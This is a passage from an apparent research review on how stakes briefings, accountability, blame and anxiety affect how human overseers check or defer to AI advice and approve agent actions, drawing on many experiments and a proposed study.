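The largest experiment found no benefit from raising the stakes with money. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The correct figure was in the table. About half of them could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The bonus had no consistent effect on accuracy, on how often people overlooked errors or on how often they changed correct figures.

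Making errors more work to correct did affect participants' behavior. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Typing a number takes a few seconds, but it made flagging more work than accepting. A screen creates the same imbalance if it lets an operator approve with one click but requires a written reason for each refusal.

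People's attitudes predicted their performance better than the bonus did. A week earlier, Beck and colleagues had surveyed participants about their views on AI and automation. Sceptical people detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, whereas people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. This doesn't prove that making people sceptical would improve their checking, since sceptics may differ in other ways. The researchers had expected first impressions to matter more, but according to the published version of *Bias in the Loop*, it made no meaningful difference whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

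*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Milano-Bicocca, compared the effect of higher stakes with that of a better adviser. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged which way most of them were going. They then saw an artificial adviser's opinion and answered again. In high-stakes rounds, they gained €20 for an accurate final answer and lost €10 for an inaccurate one. In low-stakes rounds, the amounts were €1 and €0.50.

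Introzzi built the advisers from each person's own earlier results. One was about as accurate as the person, and the other was more accurate and better at estimating its own reliability. People learned how accurate they and the adviser had been, and found out after each round whether their final answer was right. They saw the stakes only after giving their first answer, so the stakes could affect how they used the advice but not how closely they had watched the dots.

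Higher stakes tended to make people take longer without noticeably improving their final accuracy. This fits the task, because the dots had vanished and extra time did not let people look at them again. The more competent adviser improved people's use of advice more than higher stakes did.

Introzzi ran the experiment in two forms. In the first, the stakes changed from round to round. Early results suggested that people adjusted their use of advice over longer runs rather than each round, so the second form kept the stakes the same for long stretches. If overseers are equally slow to adjust, a severity label that changes with every request may have less effect than its designers hope.

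The most consistent result across these studies is that people take longer when more is at stake, but their decisions improve much less often. Johnson, Haduong and Smith, and Introzzi all report the longer times, and Enke and colleagues found the same among students in Nairobi who worked without advice.

### Whether ease of checking explains the conflict

Two ideas from these studies together offer a possible explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check advice when the benefit exceeds the effort. Johnson suggests that people who cannot confirm their own judgement defer under pressure. So higher stakes may help when an overseer can check the advice conclusively and with little effort, because the overseer is more motivated to check. When no such check exists, the overseer still wants to avoid a mistake and may follow the AI because that seems safer.

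An operator can check an AI assistant's claim that a file contains only summary totals by opening the file. But if the assistant says that a long, unfamiliar piece of code is safe, the operator may be able to do little more than reread the code, and may still be uneasy about it.

| Study | Could people check the advice? | What happened with higher stakes | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Yes, by tracing a route | Less overreliance | Yes |
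| Johnson | Only by judging the same image again | More overreliance, no gain in accuracy | Yes |
| Haduong and Smith, verdict only | No | Fewer right answers kept | Partly |
| Haduong and Smith, highlighted words | No | More right advice accepted, with no loss of self-reliance | No |
| Haduong and Smith, ChatGPT's justification | No | Worse use of both right and wrong advice | Partly |
| Introzzi | No, the dots had gone | Longer decisions, no noticeable gain in accuracy | Partly |
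| Beck and colleagues | Yes, against the table | No consistent change | No |

The studies only partly support the explanation's claim about advice people can't check. Higher stakes rarely improved decisions when people had no good way to check the advice. But only Johnson found the predicted shift towards the AI on both reliance measures, and neither change was statistically significant on its own. In Haduong and Smith's study, people who read ChatGPT's justifications accepted less of the right advice and more of the wrong advice when stakes were higher, rather than becoming more willing to accept advice in general.

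Beck and colleagues' result is the most serious difficulty for this explanation, because their study was by far the largest and people could compare each figure with its source. The bonus may have been too small to matter, or people may already have been checking as carefully as they were willing to. Some may have misread the table, as people unused to emissions reports easily could, in which case the advice was not easy to check. But this defence shows how flexible the explanation is, since almost any task can be called hard to check once its results are known.

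Johnson's task raises the same problem in reverse. The disease had a clear definition and participants could download a guide to the symptoms, so someone could fairly call the advice checkable. Johnson's result would then count against the explanation.

Another explanation, which fits the main conflict about as well, is that the hope of a reward may encourage checking while the fear of a loss disrupts it. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered people only gains, while Johnson threatened to take away a bonus and Haduong and Smith charged for each mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that people treat gains and losses differently, and that their findings may not carry over to decisions with serious consequences. This explanation doesn't easily account for Beck and colleagues' results either, since their bonus was a gain and had no consistent effect. The tasks also differed in the number of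 possible answers. Rejecting the AI's choice in a maze with four exits still leaves three options, whereas rejecting its verdict on a hotel review leaves only one.

None of these studies varied only what people were told about the harm. Johnson came closest but also varied the money at stake, and the others varied only the money. The effect of a stakes briefing alone on overseers' reliance on AI advice is therefore still unknown. Kunar and colleagues tested a passage about the harm of wrong diagnoses, but their participants searched the mammograms without advice.

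An experiment could settle much of this by varying what reviewers are told about the stakes and how easily they can check the AI's advice for themselves. Reviewers would decide on requests like the one about the invoice file, with help from an AI assistant that sometimes wrongly recommends approving and sometimes wrongly recommends refusing. Half would read that wrong approvals and needless refusals both do serious harm, and half would read a neutral line of the same length. Within each half, some reviewers would see a preview with the source of every row marked, and the others would see only the file name and a short description.

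If the effect of stakes depends on how easily reviewers can check the advice, the serious line should raise both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance among reviewers with the preview. Among reviewers without it, the line should raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. If the line made people defer to the assistant even when they could easily see its mistake in the preview, this explanation would be wrong, and fear of blame would be a more likely cause.

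## What changes when overseers must answer for their decisions

A briefing could tell the employee with the invoice file that a wrong approval would do serious harm to other people. It could also say that an auditor will ask next week why the employee approved or refused the file. The audit would affect the employee directly, because they would have to prepare an answer.

### How "you are responsible" differs from "this matters"

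Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility from accountability, which briefings often treat as the same thing. Responsibility is an obligation, such as having to check a file before approving it. Accountability is being prepared to explain one's actions to other people. A manager can remind an employee of a duty without anyone ever asking how the employee carried it out.

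Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, note that stressing the importance of a judgement and making people accountable for it sometimes have opposite effects. People tend to be overconfident when they predict how others will behave. Stressing the task's importance made them more overconfident, whereas expecting to justify their predictions made them less so. An overseer who hears only that a decision is important may therefore become more certain without becoming more accurate, while one who expects questions has a reason to look for weak points first.

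People can be accountable to a friend or a court, and for a single click or a whole year's work. In Government Executive (2017), a researcher who studies accountability concludes that most forms of it do not improve judgement, and that only specialised ones make people more self-critical.

### Three ways of preparing for questions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's theory assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer not to think harder than they need to. How they prepare for questions then depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

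If the employee knows that the auditor worries about data leaks, the easiest course is to adopt the auditor's view and refuse anything doubtful. If the employee doesn't know whether the auditor cares more about leaks or delays, the safest preparation is to think of objections to both answers, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. If the employee has already approved the file, they spend most of their effort finding reasons why that was right, which he calls defensive bolstering.

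Tetlock and colleagues tested the theory on 325 people, who gave their views on capital punishment and three other disputed policies. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to justify their views to another participant in a recorded conversation. Of the latter, some knew that the other participant was liberal, some knew that the participant was conservative, and some knew nothing about the participant's politics. Half of the people in the study wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions, and the other half afterwards.

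Two coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and considered nothing else scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. The table's last column shows how liberal people's stated positions were, also from 1 to 7.

| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position stated first | Liberalism of position, thoughts written first |
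|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People showed all three responses. Those who knew nothing about the listener wrote the most complex thoughts, provided they wrote them before stating a position. Those who knew the listener's politics shifted their own views towards the listener's. Among people who had already stated a position, those who would have to justify it thought in simpler terms than those who wouldn't.

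Tetlock and colleagues were surprised that people who stated their positions straight away did not move towards the listener's politics. The researchers suggest that moving towards an audience takes some thought, because people first have to imagine how the audience sees the issue. An overseer who spends longer on a decision could therefore be using the time to work out what a manager wants to hear.

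The policies had no right answers, so the experiment can't show that complex thinking led to better conclusions. Even the highest average complexity score was only about 2 out of 7. Thinking harder can also make judgments worse. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers cite an experiment in which accountable people were more easily distracted by details that were barely relevant to the answer, and an agent's activity log is full of such details.

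### When accountability improves thinking

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before they decided, and when they did not know the audience's views. The reviewed research also tended to favour asking people how they reached a decision over judging them on its outcome. The researcher in Government Executive adds that people have to respect the audience.

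The timing matters because people who have already decided tend to defend themselves. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. An operator who has approved an agent's first ten steps is in a similar position at the eleventh, because refusing it may mean admitting that an earlier approval was a mistake.

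One of the conditions under which accountability helps is that overseers don't know the views of the people they answer to. This is hard to arrange at work, where, as Wilkins points out, employees usually know what their managers think. A stakes briefing makes it harder still, because a description of the damage that one bad approval could do also reveals what the employer worries about. After a one-sided briefing, an accountable overseer could satisfy the employer by refusing more requests, without examining any of them more closely.

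### Answering for the method or for the result

The auditor would ask what the employee looked at and why they thought it was enough if the employee were held to process accountability, but only whether the decision was right if they were held to outcome accountability.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review laboratory studies in which process accountability usually worked better than outcome accountability. People who answered for their method searched for information more thoroughly, gave more realistic probabilities and were less inclined to keep spending money on failing projects. A demand for results can cause stress and gives no guidance on how to achieve them. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compare it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

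However, the advantage depends on the task. De Langhe and colleagues found that outcome accountability hurt performance on simple tasks that people could solve by analysis, but helped on tasks that required judging a case as a whole.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to organisations. Participants seldom knew what the experimenter considered a good method, so they had to prepare for any reasonable criticism. Employers usually publish a procedure, which an overseer can follow exactly without thinking. Experimenters may also have treated the process groups with more respect, by interviewing them about their reasoning while many people in the outcome groups received only a bonus. Wording can also make an instruction more respectful, as when it says "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain".

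Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as a North Korean missile test before June 2015. They all received the same 90-minute training, and the researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their method or both equally.

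Half of the method score came from behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of how useful the written reasons were.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The last column of the table shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to get each score.

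| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Method | 0.330 | 59% |

The difference was smaller for individual forecasters than for these group averages. Those who answered for their method were only slightly less accurate than those who answered for results. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the difference appeared mainly on later ones, which suggests that people who answered for results learned more as they went.

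In a separate comparison, forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.411, while a group who answered for accuracy scored 0.282. This is poor evidence that accountability itself helps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to the unaccountable group, which received neither training nor feedback. Training probably made little difference, since untrained forecasters who answered for accuracy scored 0.269, but the lack of feedback could explain much of the gap.

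Process accountability did help other people. When readers saw a justification from someone who answered for method, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% when that person answered for accuracy. In every group, about 85% of these changes were improvements. Raters who have to give good reasons might likewise help their colleagues more than themselves.

Forecasters found out what had happened, usually within months. Operators may never find out that an action they approved did harm, so they have much less to learn from. Where serious faults are rare, it is also hard to tell from results who is doing the job well. Suppose two operators each meet five serious faults a year, and one catches 70% of them on average and the other 40%. By luck alone, the worse operator will do at least as well as the better one in about one year out of four.

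Judging the method avoids this problem, but a habit that goes with good judgement may stop being a sign of it when people have to answer for the habit. In the tournament, forecasters who reported using the training guidelines more were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to follow them was the least accurate of the three. The bonus for independent answers in Holstein and colleagues' study had a similar effect, since much of the independence it produced was fake.

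### Accountable people and automated aids

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports one of the first experiments with automated aids. In a simulated cockpit, people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were less prone to automation bias. The difference may partly reflect the kind of person who feels accountable, rather than the effect of accountability itself.

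Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed this in 2000 with another simulated flying task. According to *Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring, the researchers told some participants beforehand that they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the automated aid's recommendations more and made better decisions. Wilkins reports that they made fewer omission and commission errors.

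This was outcome accountability, which had looked less useful in the laboratory studies without automation. It may have worked here because performance on the task was limited by effort. In the version that Skitka described to NASA, participants could catch the aid's mistakes by glancing at the gauges.

The result did not hold for airline pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

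One plausible reason is that airline pilots already answer to their employers and regulators for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. The finding about felt accountability is harder to interpret, because the researchers looked for it only after the planned comparison had failed, and because careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. It doesn't show that an airline could make careless pilots careful by making them feel accountable.

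Later experiments are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, by Shah and Bliss, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but only if they were not accountable. Accountability may have made students depend less on the worse aid, but with only about 13 students for each combination of aid and accountability, the lack of a difference among accountable students could also be due to chance.

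Wilkins tested whether the effect requires an authority figure in the room. Forty people managed resources alongside an AI agent. Half expected an interview about it afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. Those who expected an interview shared more resources with the agent, and the scores of both the person and the agent changed. The two groups did not differ significantly in combined score or in how prepared people felt to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the accountable group took longer. Accountability evidently changed how people treated the AI, but sharing more with an AI partner doesn't involve the same skill as noticing its mistakes.

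### Reminding people of their duty or warning them of errors

*Check the box!* compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning that the AI could be wrong. The 93 participants, mostly students, played recruiters and chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard showed ratings of the applicants that participants believed came from AI. For each job, the researchers made the dashboard overrate two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrate one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

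Everyone read how the dashboard worked. One group also read how the AI produced its ratings, and that they should check all relevant information before deciding because similar systems had made errors. Another group read that EU data protection law gives applicants a right not to face a purely automated decision. This group also read that they therefore had to verify the ratings, were responsible for the selection and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

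| Extra instruction | Detailed pages opened, first job | Right applicants chosen, first job | Right applicants chosen, second job | Participants' rating of their own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| The AI can make errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| You are responsible | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

People who received the reminder felt more responsible than those who didn't (3.50 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not check significantly more. The warning about errors increased checking. Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices.

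Both instructions told people to verify the ratings, so that probably doesn't explain why only one had a clear effect. The warning also gave people a reason to expect problems, which a sense of responsibility alone does not.

The difference between the two instructions is less certain than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the reminder's effect runs from about four fewer detailed pages to eight more, so the reminder could have worked as well as the warning, which added about seven. Being in an experiment may also have already made participants feel accountable.

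The paper suggests that the reminder failed because only accountability for process, not for outcomes, improves performance. That explanation fits the instructions poorly, since participants knew before they decided that they would be questioned about their reasoning, which is process accountability. The announcement may have been too vague to worry anyone, or the legal language may have made it sound like a formality.

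The extra checking that the warning produced did not lead to better choices either. Across all participants, those who opened more pages chose better applicants (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5). But most people already chose at least four of the right five, so there was little room to improve. The warning did make people think more highly of their own decisions. An organisation that surveyed its overseers after such a briefing could therefore wrongly conclude that the briefing had improved their decisions.

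An older flight experiment also suggests that information works better than reminders. *Check the box!* recounts that Skitka and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the aid's output. These participants did better than those who received no such teaching and those who were only prompted to verify. The same study found that two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Adding a second responsible person doesn't add a check if each leaves the checking to the other, as people may also leave it to a machine.

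### When the easiest decision to defend is the wrong one

The rule for ideal thresholds uses the harm that each error does. An overseer who wants to avoid trouble will use the blame that each error brings instead. If b_M is the blame for a miss and b_FA is the blame for a false alarm, this overseer flags a case when:

p > b_FA / (b_FA + b_M)

When an AI gives advice, the blame for each error depends on what the AI said. Someone who approved a bad request on the AI's recommendation can share the blame, but someone who approved it against the AI's advice can't. Suppose that a miss costs the company $90 and a needless refusal costs $10, so that the right cut-off is 10%, and that the employee expects these amounts of blame:

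| The AI recommends | Blame for a miss | Blame for a false alarm | Employee refuses if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| Refusing | 98 | 2 | 2% |

The employee will follow the AI whenever they think the chance of a fault is between 2% and 60%. Suppose the AI recommends approving ten requests, and the employee correctly thinks each has a 30% chance of being faulty. Approving them all costs the company $270 on average, compared with $70 for refusing them all. But approving them brings the employee 60 units of blame on average, compared with 210 for refusing, so the employee approves them despite seeing the danger.

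An employee who cares about both the company's losses and personal blame will have a cut-off between 10% and 60% for these requests. The more a briefing makes the employee worry about blame, the closer the cut-off moves to 60%. Here, telling the employee "you are personally responsible" would increase overreliance even if the employee judged the evidence the same way.

Much of the evidence for this kind of defensive decision comes from people who had no AI adviser. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. Chang and colleagues describe following standard practice as a prudent strategy, because people who get bad results can say they did what everyone recommends. As employers adopt AI tools,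 following their advice may become the standard practice.

Whether it does depends on what overseers think their superiors believe about AI. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, propose that managers who report to someone may expect that person to value an algorithm's advice. If they expected their superior to distrust algorithms, the same desire for approval would push them to overrule the algorithm. This is Tetlock's first response, except that managers conform to the audience's opinion of the AI rather than to its politics.

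Other results suggest that accountability can reduce deference. In the flight simulations, it made people check their aid more. In the study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who earned money for correct predictions tended to abandon a useful formula. Patil and colleagues treat this payment as outcome accountability and suggest that it can motivate people to look for a better method than the established one. Overseers who did the same with a good AI adviser would rely on it too little.

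Overseers may also need evidence to justify overruling the AI. Accountable participants in the flying task could safely ignore the aid because the gauges would have shown who was right. A radiologist with only a bad feeling about a scan has no such evidence. This would explain why accountability sometimes leads people to check the AI and sometimes to defer to it, but these experiments did not vary how easily people could defend overruling the aid.

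Blame can also increase false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers describe three intelligence analysts who are equally good at telling whether a country is building nuclear weapons but need different amounts of evidence to report it, depending on which mistake they think their job requires them to avoid. Within a few years, critics faulted the US intelligence agencies both for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for wrongly warning that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

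An analyst who has overestimated a threat can also use what Tetlock and Mellers call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence and argue that underestimating it would have been far worse. That is sometimes true, but analysts can argue this whether or not they looked at the evidence carefully.

Punishing only one kind of mistake can greatly increase the total harm from mistakes. Suppose again that an overseer with a d′ of 1.5 reviews 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. At the ideal threshold, the total loss is about 146, counting one false alarm as 1. If the employer blames the overseer 99 times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, the overseer catches about 11 more harmful actions but refuses about 350 more harmless ones. The total loss rises to about 400, even though the overseer's record on misses looks much better.

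An automated monitor could produce both problems in the same overseer. When the monitor raises an alarm, ignoring it is hard to defend, so the overseer refuses the action even if the alarm looks mistaken. When there is no alarm, the overseer can cite that if something goes wrong. A marked preview of the invoice file, with the source of every row, helps in either case because it gives the employee something to show the auditor.

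## Fear, pressure and performance

An employee who has read that a wrong approval could do serious harm, and who expects an auditor's questions next week, may be anxious while deciding about the invoice file. A briefing could therefore backfire if it makes overseers anxious and the anxiety worsens their judgement.

Many studies measure only one of these steps. Researchers usually say that someone "chokes under pressure" when that person does worse because doing well matters more. *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* takes this definition from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, and it doesn't cover how the person feels. Studies of frightening messages usually measure whether people were persuaded, not how well they did a task.

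People can also feel anxious without doing worse. *Focus of attention in musical learning and music performance* describes processing efficiency theory, which holds that anxiety first makes people work less efficiently. An anxious reviewer may read the same log three times and still reach the right answer. Performance drops only when anxiety takes up so much mental capacity that extra effort can't make up for it. The longer decision times in high-stakes experiments could therefore reflect either anxiety or care.

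### What Yerkes and Dodson found

According to a popular rule, people perform best when they are moderately aroused, meaning alert but not agitated, so a graph of performance against arousal would look like an upside-down U. Writers often call this the Yerkes-Dodson law, but Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, studied neither people nor arousal.

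They trained 40 mice to enter a white passage instead of a black one, giving each mouse an electric shock whenever it started into the black one. They counted how many attempts each mouse needed before it chose correctly 30 times in a row. They also varied the task's difficulty by changing how much the two passages differed in brightness.

| Difference in brightness | Shock strengths tested | Mice per strength | Shock with the fastest learning |
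|---|---|---|---|
| Large (easy) | 5 | 4 | 420 units, the strongest |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | About 300 units, the middle one |
| Small (hard) | 4 | 2 | 195 units, near the weak end |

On the easy task, mice generally learned faster as the shocks got stronger, up to the strongest shock the researchers thought safe. The upside-down U appeared only on the other two tasks, and the hardest was tested on just two mice at each shock strength. Mice that got strong shocks chose as quickly as the others but less carefully.

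*Yerkes-Dodson* (Teigen, 1994) traces how later writers extended this finding about shocks and learning far beyond its original form. The general version is hard to test unless researchers measure arousal, because it can explain either result. If a warning improves performance, people must have been below the level of arousal at which they perform best, and if it harms performance, they must have been above it. The experiment suggests that pressure may start to harm performance at a lower level on difficult tasks than on easy ones, but a study of mice avoiding shocks is weak evidence about people reading code.

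### Very large rewards

In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2005) cite the Yerkes-Dodson law as a reason very large rewards might make people perform worse. They tested this in a rural Indian town, where they could afford rewards that were large by local standards. They randomly assigned 87 residents to play six games for a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, with half the prize for a good but not excellent score. The largest prize was close to an average month's spending per person in rural India.

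| Game | Share of possible winnings, 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting metal pieces into a frame | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| Repeating a sequence of lights | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| Recalling the last three digits heard | 54% | 55% | 40% |
| Steering a ball through a maze | 43% | 27% | 16% |
| Throwing balls at a target | 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Rolling a ball along two rods | 23% | 22% | 10% |
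| All games | 35% | 37% | 20% |

People playing for 400 rupees won a much smaller share of the possible money than the other two groups. The drop is statistically clear across all the games combined, but among individual games it is clear only for frame, lights and maze. Each group had only about 29 people.

In a second experiment, 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did two four-minute tasks, each once for up to $30 and once for up to $300. One task was to press two keys alternately as fast as possible. The other was to find the two numbers in a grid of twelve that added up to ten. With the larger reward, the students pressed the keys faster but did worse at the adding task. The larger reward evidently made them try harder at key-pressing, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain why they did worse at adding. Checking an AI's work is much more like the adding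 task than the key-pressing.

The third experiment kept the pay the same and added an audience. Working alone, 39 students at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in a minute, compared with 0.67 when they stood up and worked in front of the group. For an overseer, working in front of a group is more like being watched by a supervisor than like reading a written warning.

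### Later tests of the effect

In *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses* (Macera, 2025), 293 students in Chile did the adding task for similar rewards. Among the 144 who came without knowing the task, the average number of correct grids was 6.18 with the smaller reward and 5.82 with the larger one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 3%.

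Other students could practise for up to 20 minutes before the paid rounds, and the larger reward improved their scores by 9%. A third group had answered an advertisement that included the question "Are you fast at adding up numbers?", and their scores rose by 12% with the larger reward. Both increases were statistically significant. Professional overseers have usually chosen the work and practised it, so they may resemble these two groups more than people who are new to a task.

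Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, registered their analysis in advance and gave 149 people, mostly students in Denmark, the adding task and anagrams. People who earned 10 kroner per correct answer did not perform reliably better or worse than people who earned 2 kroner, and they didn't report more effort. But even the best-paid participant earned only about €63, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very large rewards used in India.

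Earlier experiments on similar thinking tasks produced conflicting results. In Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz's review, three papers found that higher rewards improved performance, two found they worsened it and five found no clear difference. One paper is counted twice because its results were mixed. The reviewers suspect that researchers publish null results less often. Enke and colleagues found no reliable harm from a bonus larger than a month's income, although their students had no time limit.

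High rewards can harm performance, but they don't do so consistently, and the harm is usually modest. *Endogenous cortisol correlates with performance under pressure on a working memory task* notes that human studies often find small changes in only some of the participants. A small average drop could still matter if it came from a few overseers who did much worse.

### Worry and overthinking

*Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) describes two explanations for choking. According to distraction theories, worries compete with the task for attention and use up working memory, the limited amount of information a person can hold in mind and work with at once. According to explicit monitoring theories, pressure makes people focus too closely on how they carry out a skill. For example, golfers who think about each part of a swing may disrupt a movement they normally make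 without thinking.

Different kinds of pressure can produce these problems. *Pressure in the spotlight* describes DeCaro and colleagues' distinction between outcome pressure, which comes from what depends on the result, and monitoring pressure, which comes from being watched. Outcome pressure gives people something to worry about, while monitoring pressure draws their attention to how they are performing. Telling overseers the stakes mainly adds outcome pressure, while recording their screens or having a supervisor in the room adds monitoring pressure.

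Distraction is the more likely problem for people reviewing text or code. To judge the invoice request, the employee has to remember what the company said not to send, which file the agent read earlier and who will receive the attachment. Thinking about the consequences of a mistake makes it easier to forget one of these facts. A screen that shows them together leaves less to remember, so worry should do less harm.

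Pressure could harm the performance of the most capable reviewers the most. *Under pressure*, a review of research on humans and other animals, reports that people with more working memory were more likely to choke on complex maths problems. One explanation is that they normally use demanding methods that others can't manage, and worry reduces the working memory available for those methods. An overseer who usually traces every step of an agent's work might fall back on a shortcut when worried.

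Explicit monitoring could matter more for images. *Choking under pressure*, a review of how rewards can harm performance, explains that practice turns rules people follow step by step into fast skills they can't easily put into words. An experienced radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance may have such a skill, and thinking consciously through each step could disrupt it. However, much of the evidence for this theory comes from studies of physical movements, so it is uncertain whether the theory applies to reading scans.

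Evidence from professional sport is hard to apply to oversight. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz report that higher stakes were generally linked to worse performance in basketball, tennis, biathlon and golf. For example, golfers putted worse when more money depended on the putt. A study of football penalties found no general effect, though players did worse at home. These athletes had far more training than most laboratory participants, so experience doesn't always prevent choking. But the stakes weren't assigned at random, and a decisive putt also differs from an ordinary one in its audience and the status it brings. Reviewing an agent's log also doesn't require the delicate movements that pressure can disrupt.

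### What an anxious reviewer may notice or miss

Attentional control theory gives a more detailed account of distraction. It holds that a goal-directed system keeps attention on what a person is trying to do, while a stimulus-driven system moves it to whatever stands out. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, explains that anxiety upsets the balance between the two systems and draws attention towards possible threats.

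The theory implies that anxious reviewers will be quicker to notice threatening material, such as a command containing the word "delete", and will find it harder to ignore once they have established that it is harmless. They may also search less widely, because their attention keeps returning to whatever looks dangerous. Ariely and colleagues cite older work by Easterbrook that links strong motivation to a narrower focus of attention.

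Anxiety could help an employee notice a fault that looks dangerous, but the file in the invoice request has an ordinary name and is going to a permitted recipient. An anxious employee might study an alarming but harmless line elsewhere in the log and never open the attachment. They would then be more likely to refuse harmless requests that look alarming and to approve harmful ones that look routine. An increase in both errors would mean a loss of sensitivity, not just a lower threshold for refusal.

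The theory does not predict whether false alarms would rise overall, because that depends on how many harmless requests look threatening. Kunar and colleagues' emotive passage about breast screening reduced misses without clearly raising false alarms, which is some reason to doubt that a written message would raise them. But the participants were looking for one kind of abnormality, and the passage directed their worry at it, whereas an operator may not know what a harmful action will look like.

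Anxiety could also make people avoid the decision. An operator who can't tell whether a cryptic command is safe can end the discomfort by refusing it, handing it to a colleague or approving it without thinking further. Handing it to a colleague makes sense if the colleague knows more, but otherwise it only delays the work.

### When frightening messages work

Researchers have studied this kind of avoidance in work on fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to act on it. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, explains fear appeals with the extended parallel process model, in which people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or irrelevant, they ignore the message.

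If a threat seems serious, people consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. For example, someone worried about skin cancer who trusts sunscreen will use it. People who think they can do nothing try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the message. Witte uses the term "critical point" for when the threat begins to outweigh people's belief that they can deal with it.

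On this model, the same warning could affect two operators differently. One can open the invoice file and check it against the company's restriction, and the warning gives them a reason to do that. The other sees only a file name and two buttons, so if they take the warning seriously, they can do little about their fear except suppress it.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested such predictions in *Appealing to Fear* by combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, which is a fairly small effect.

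| Type of message or behaviour | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
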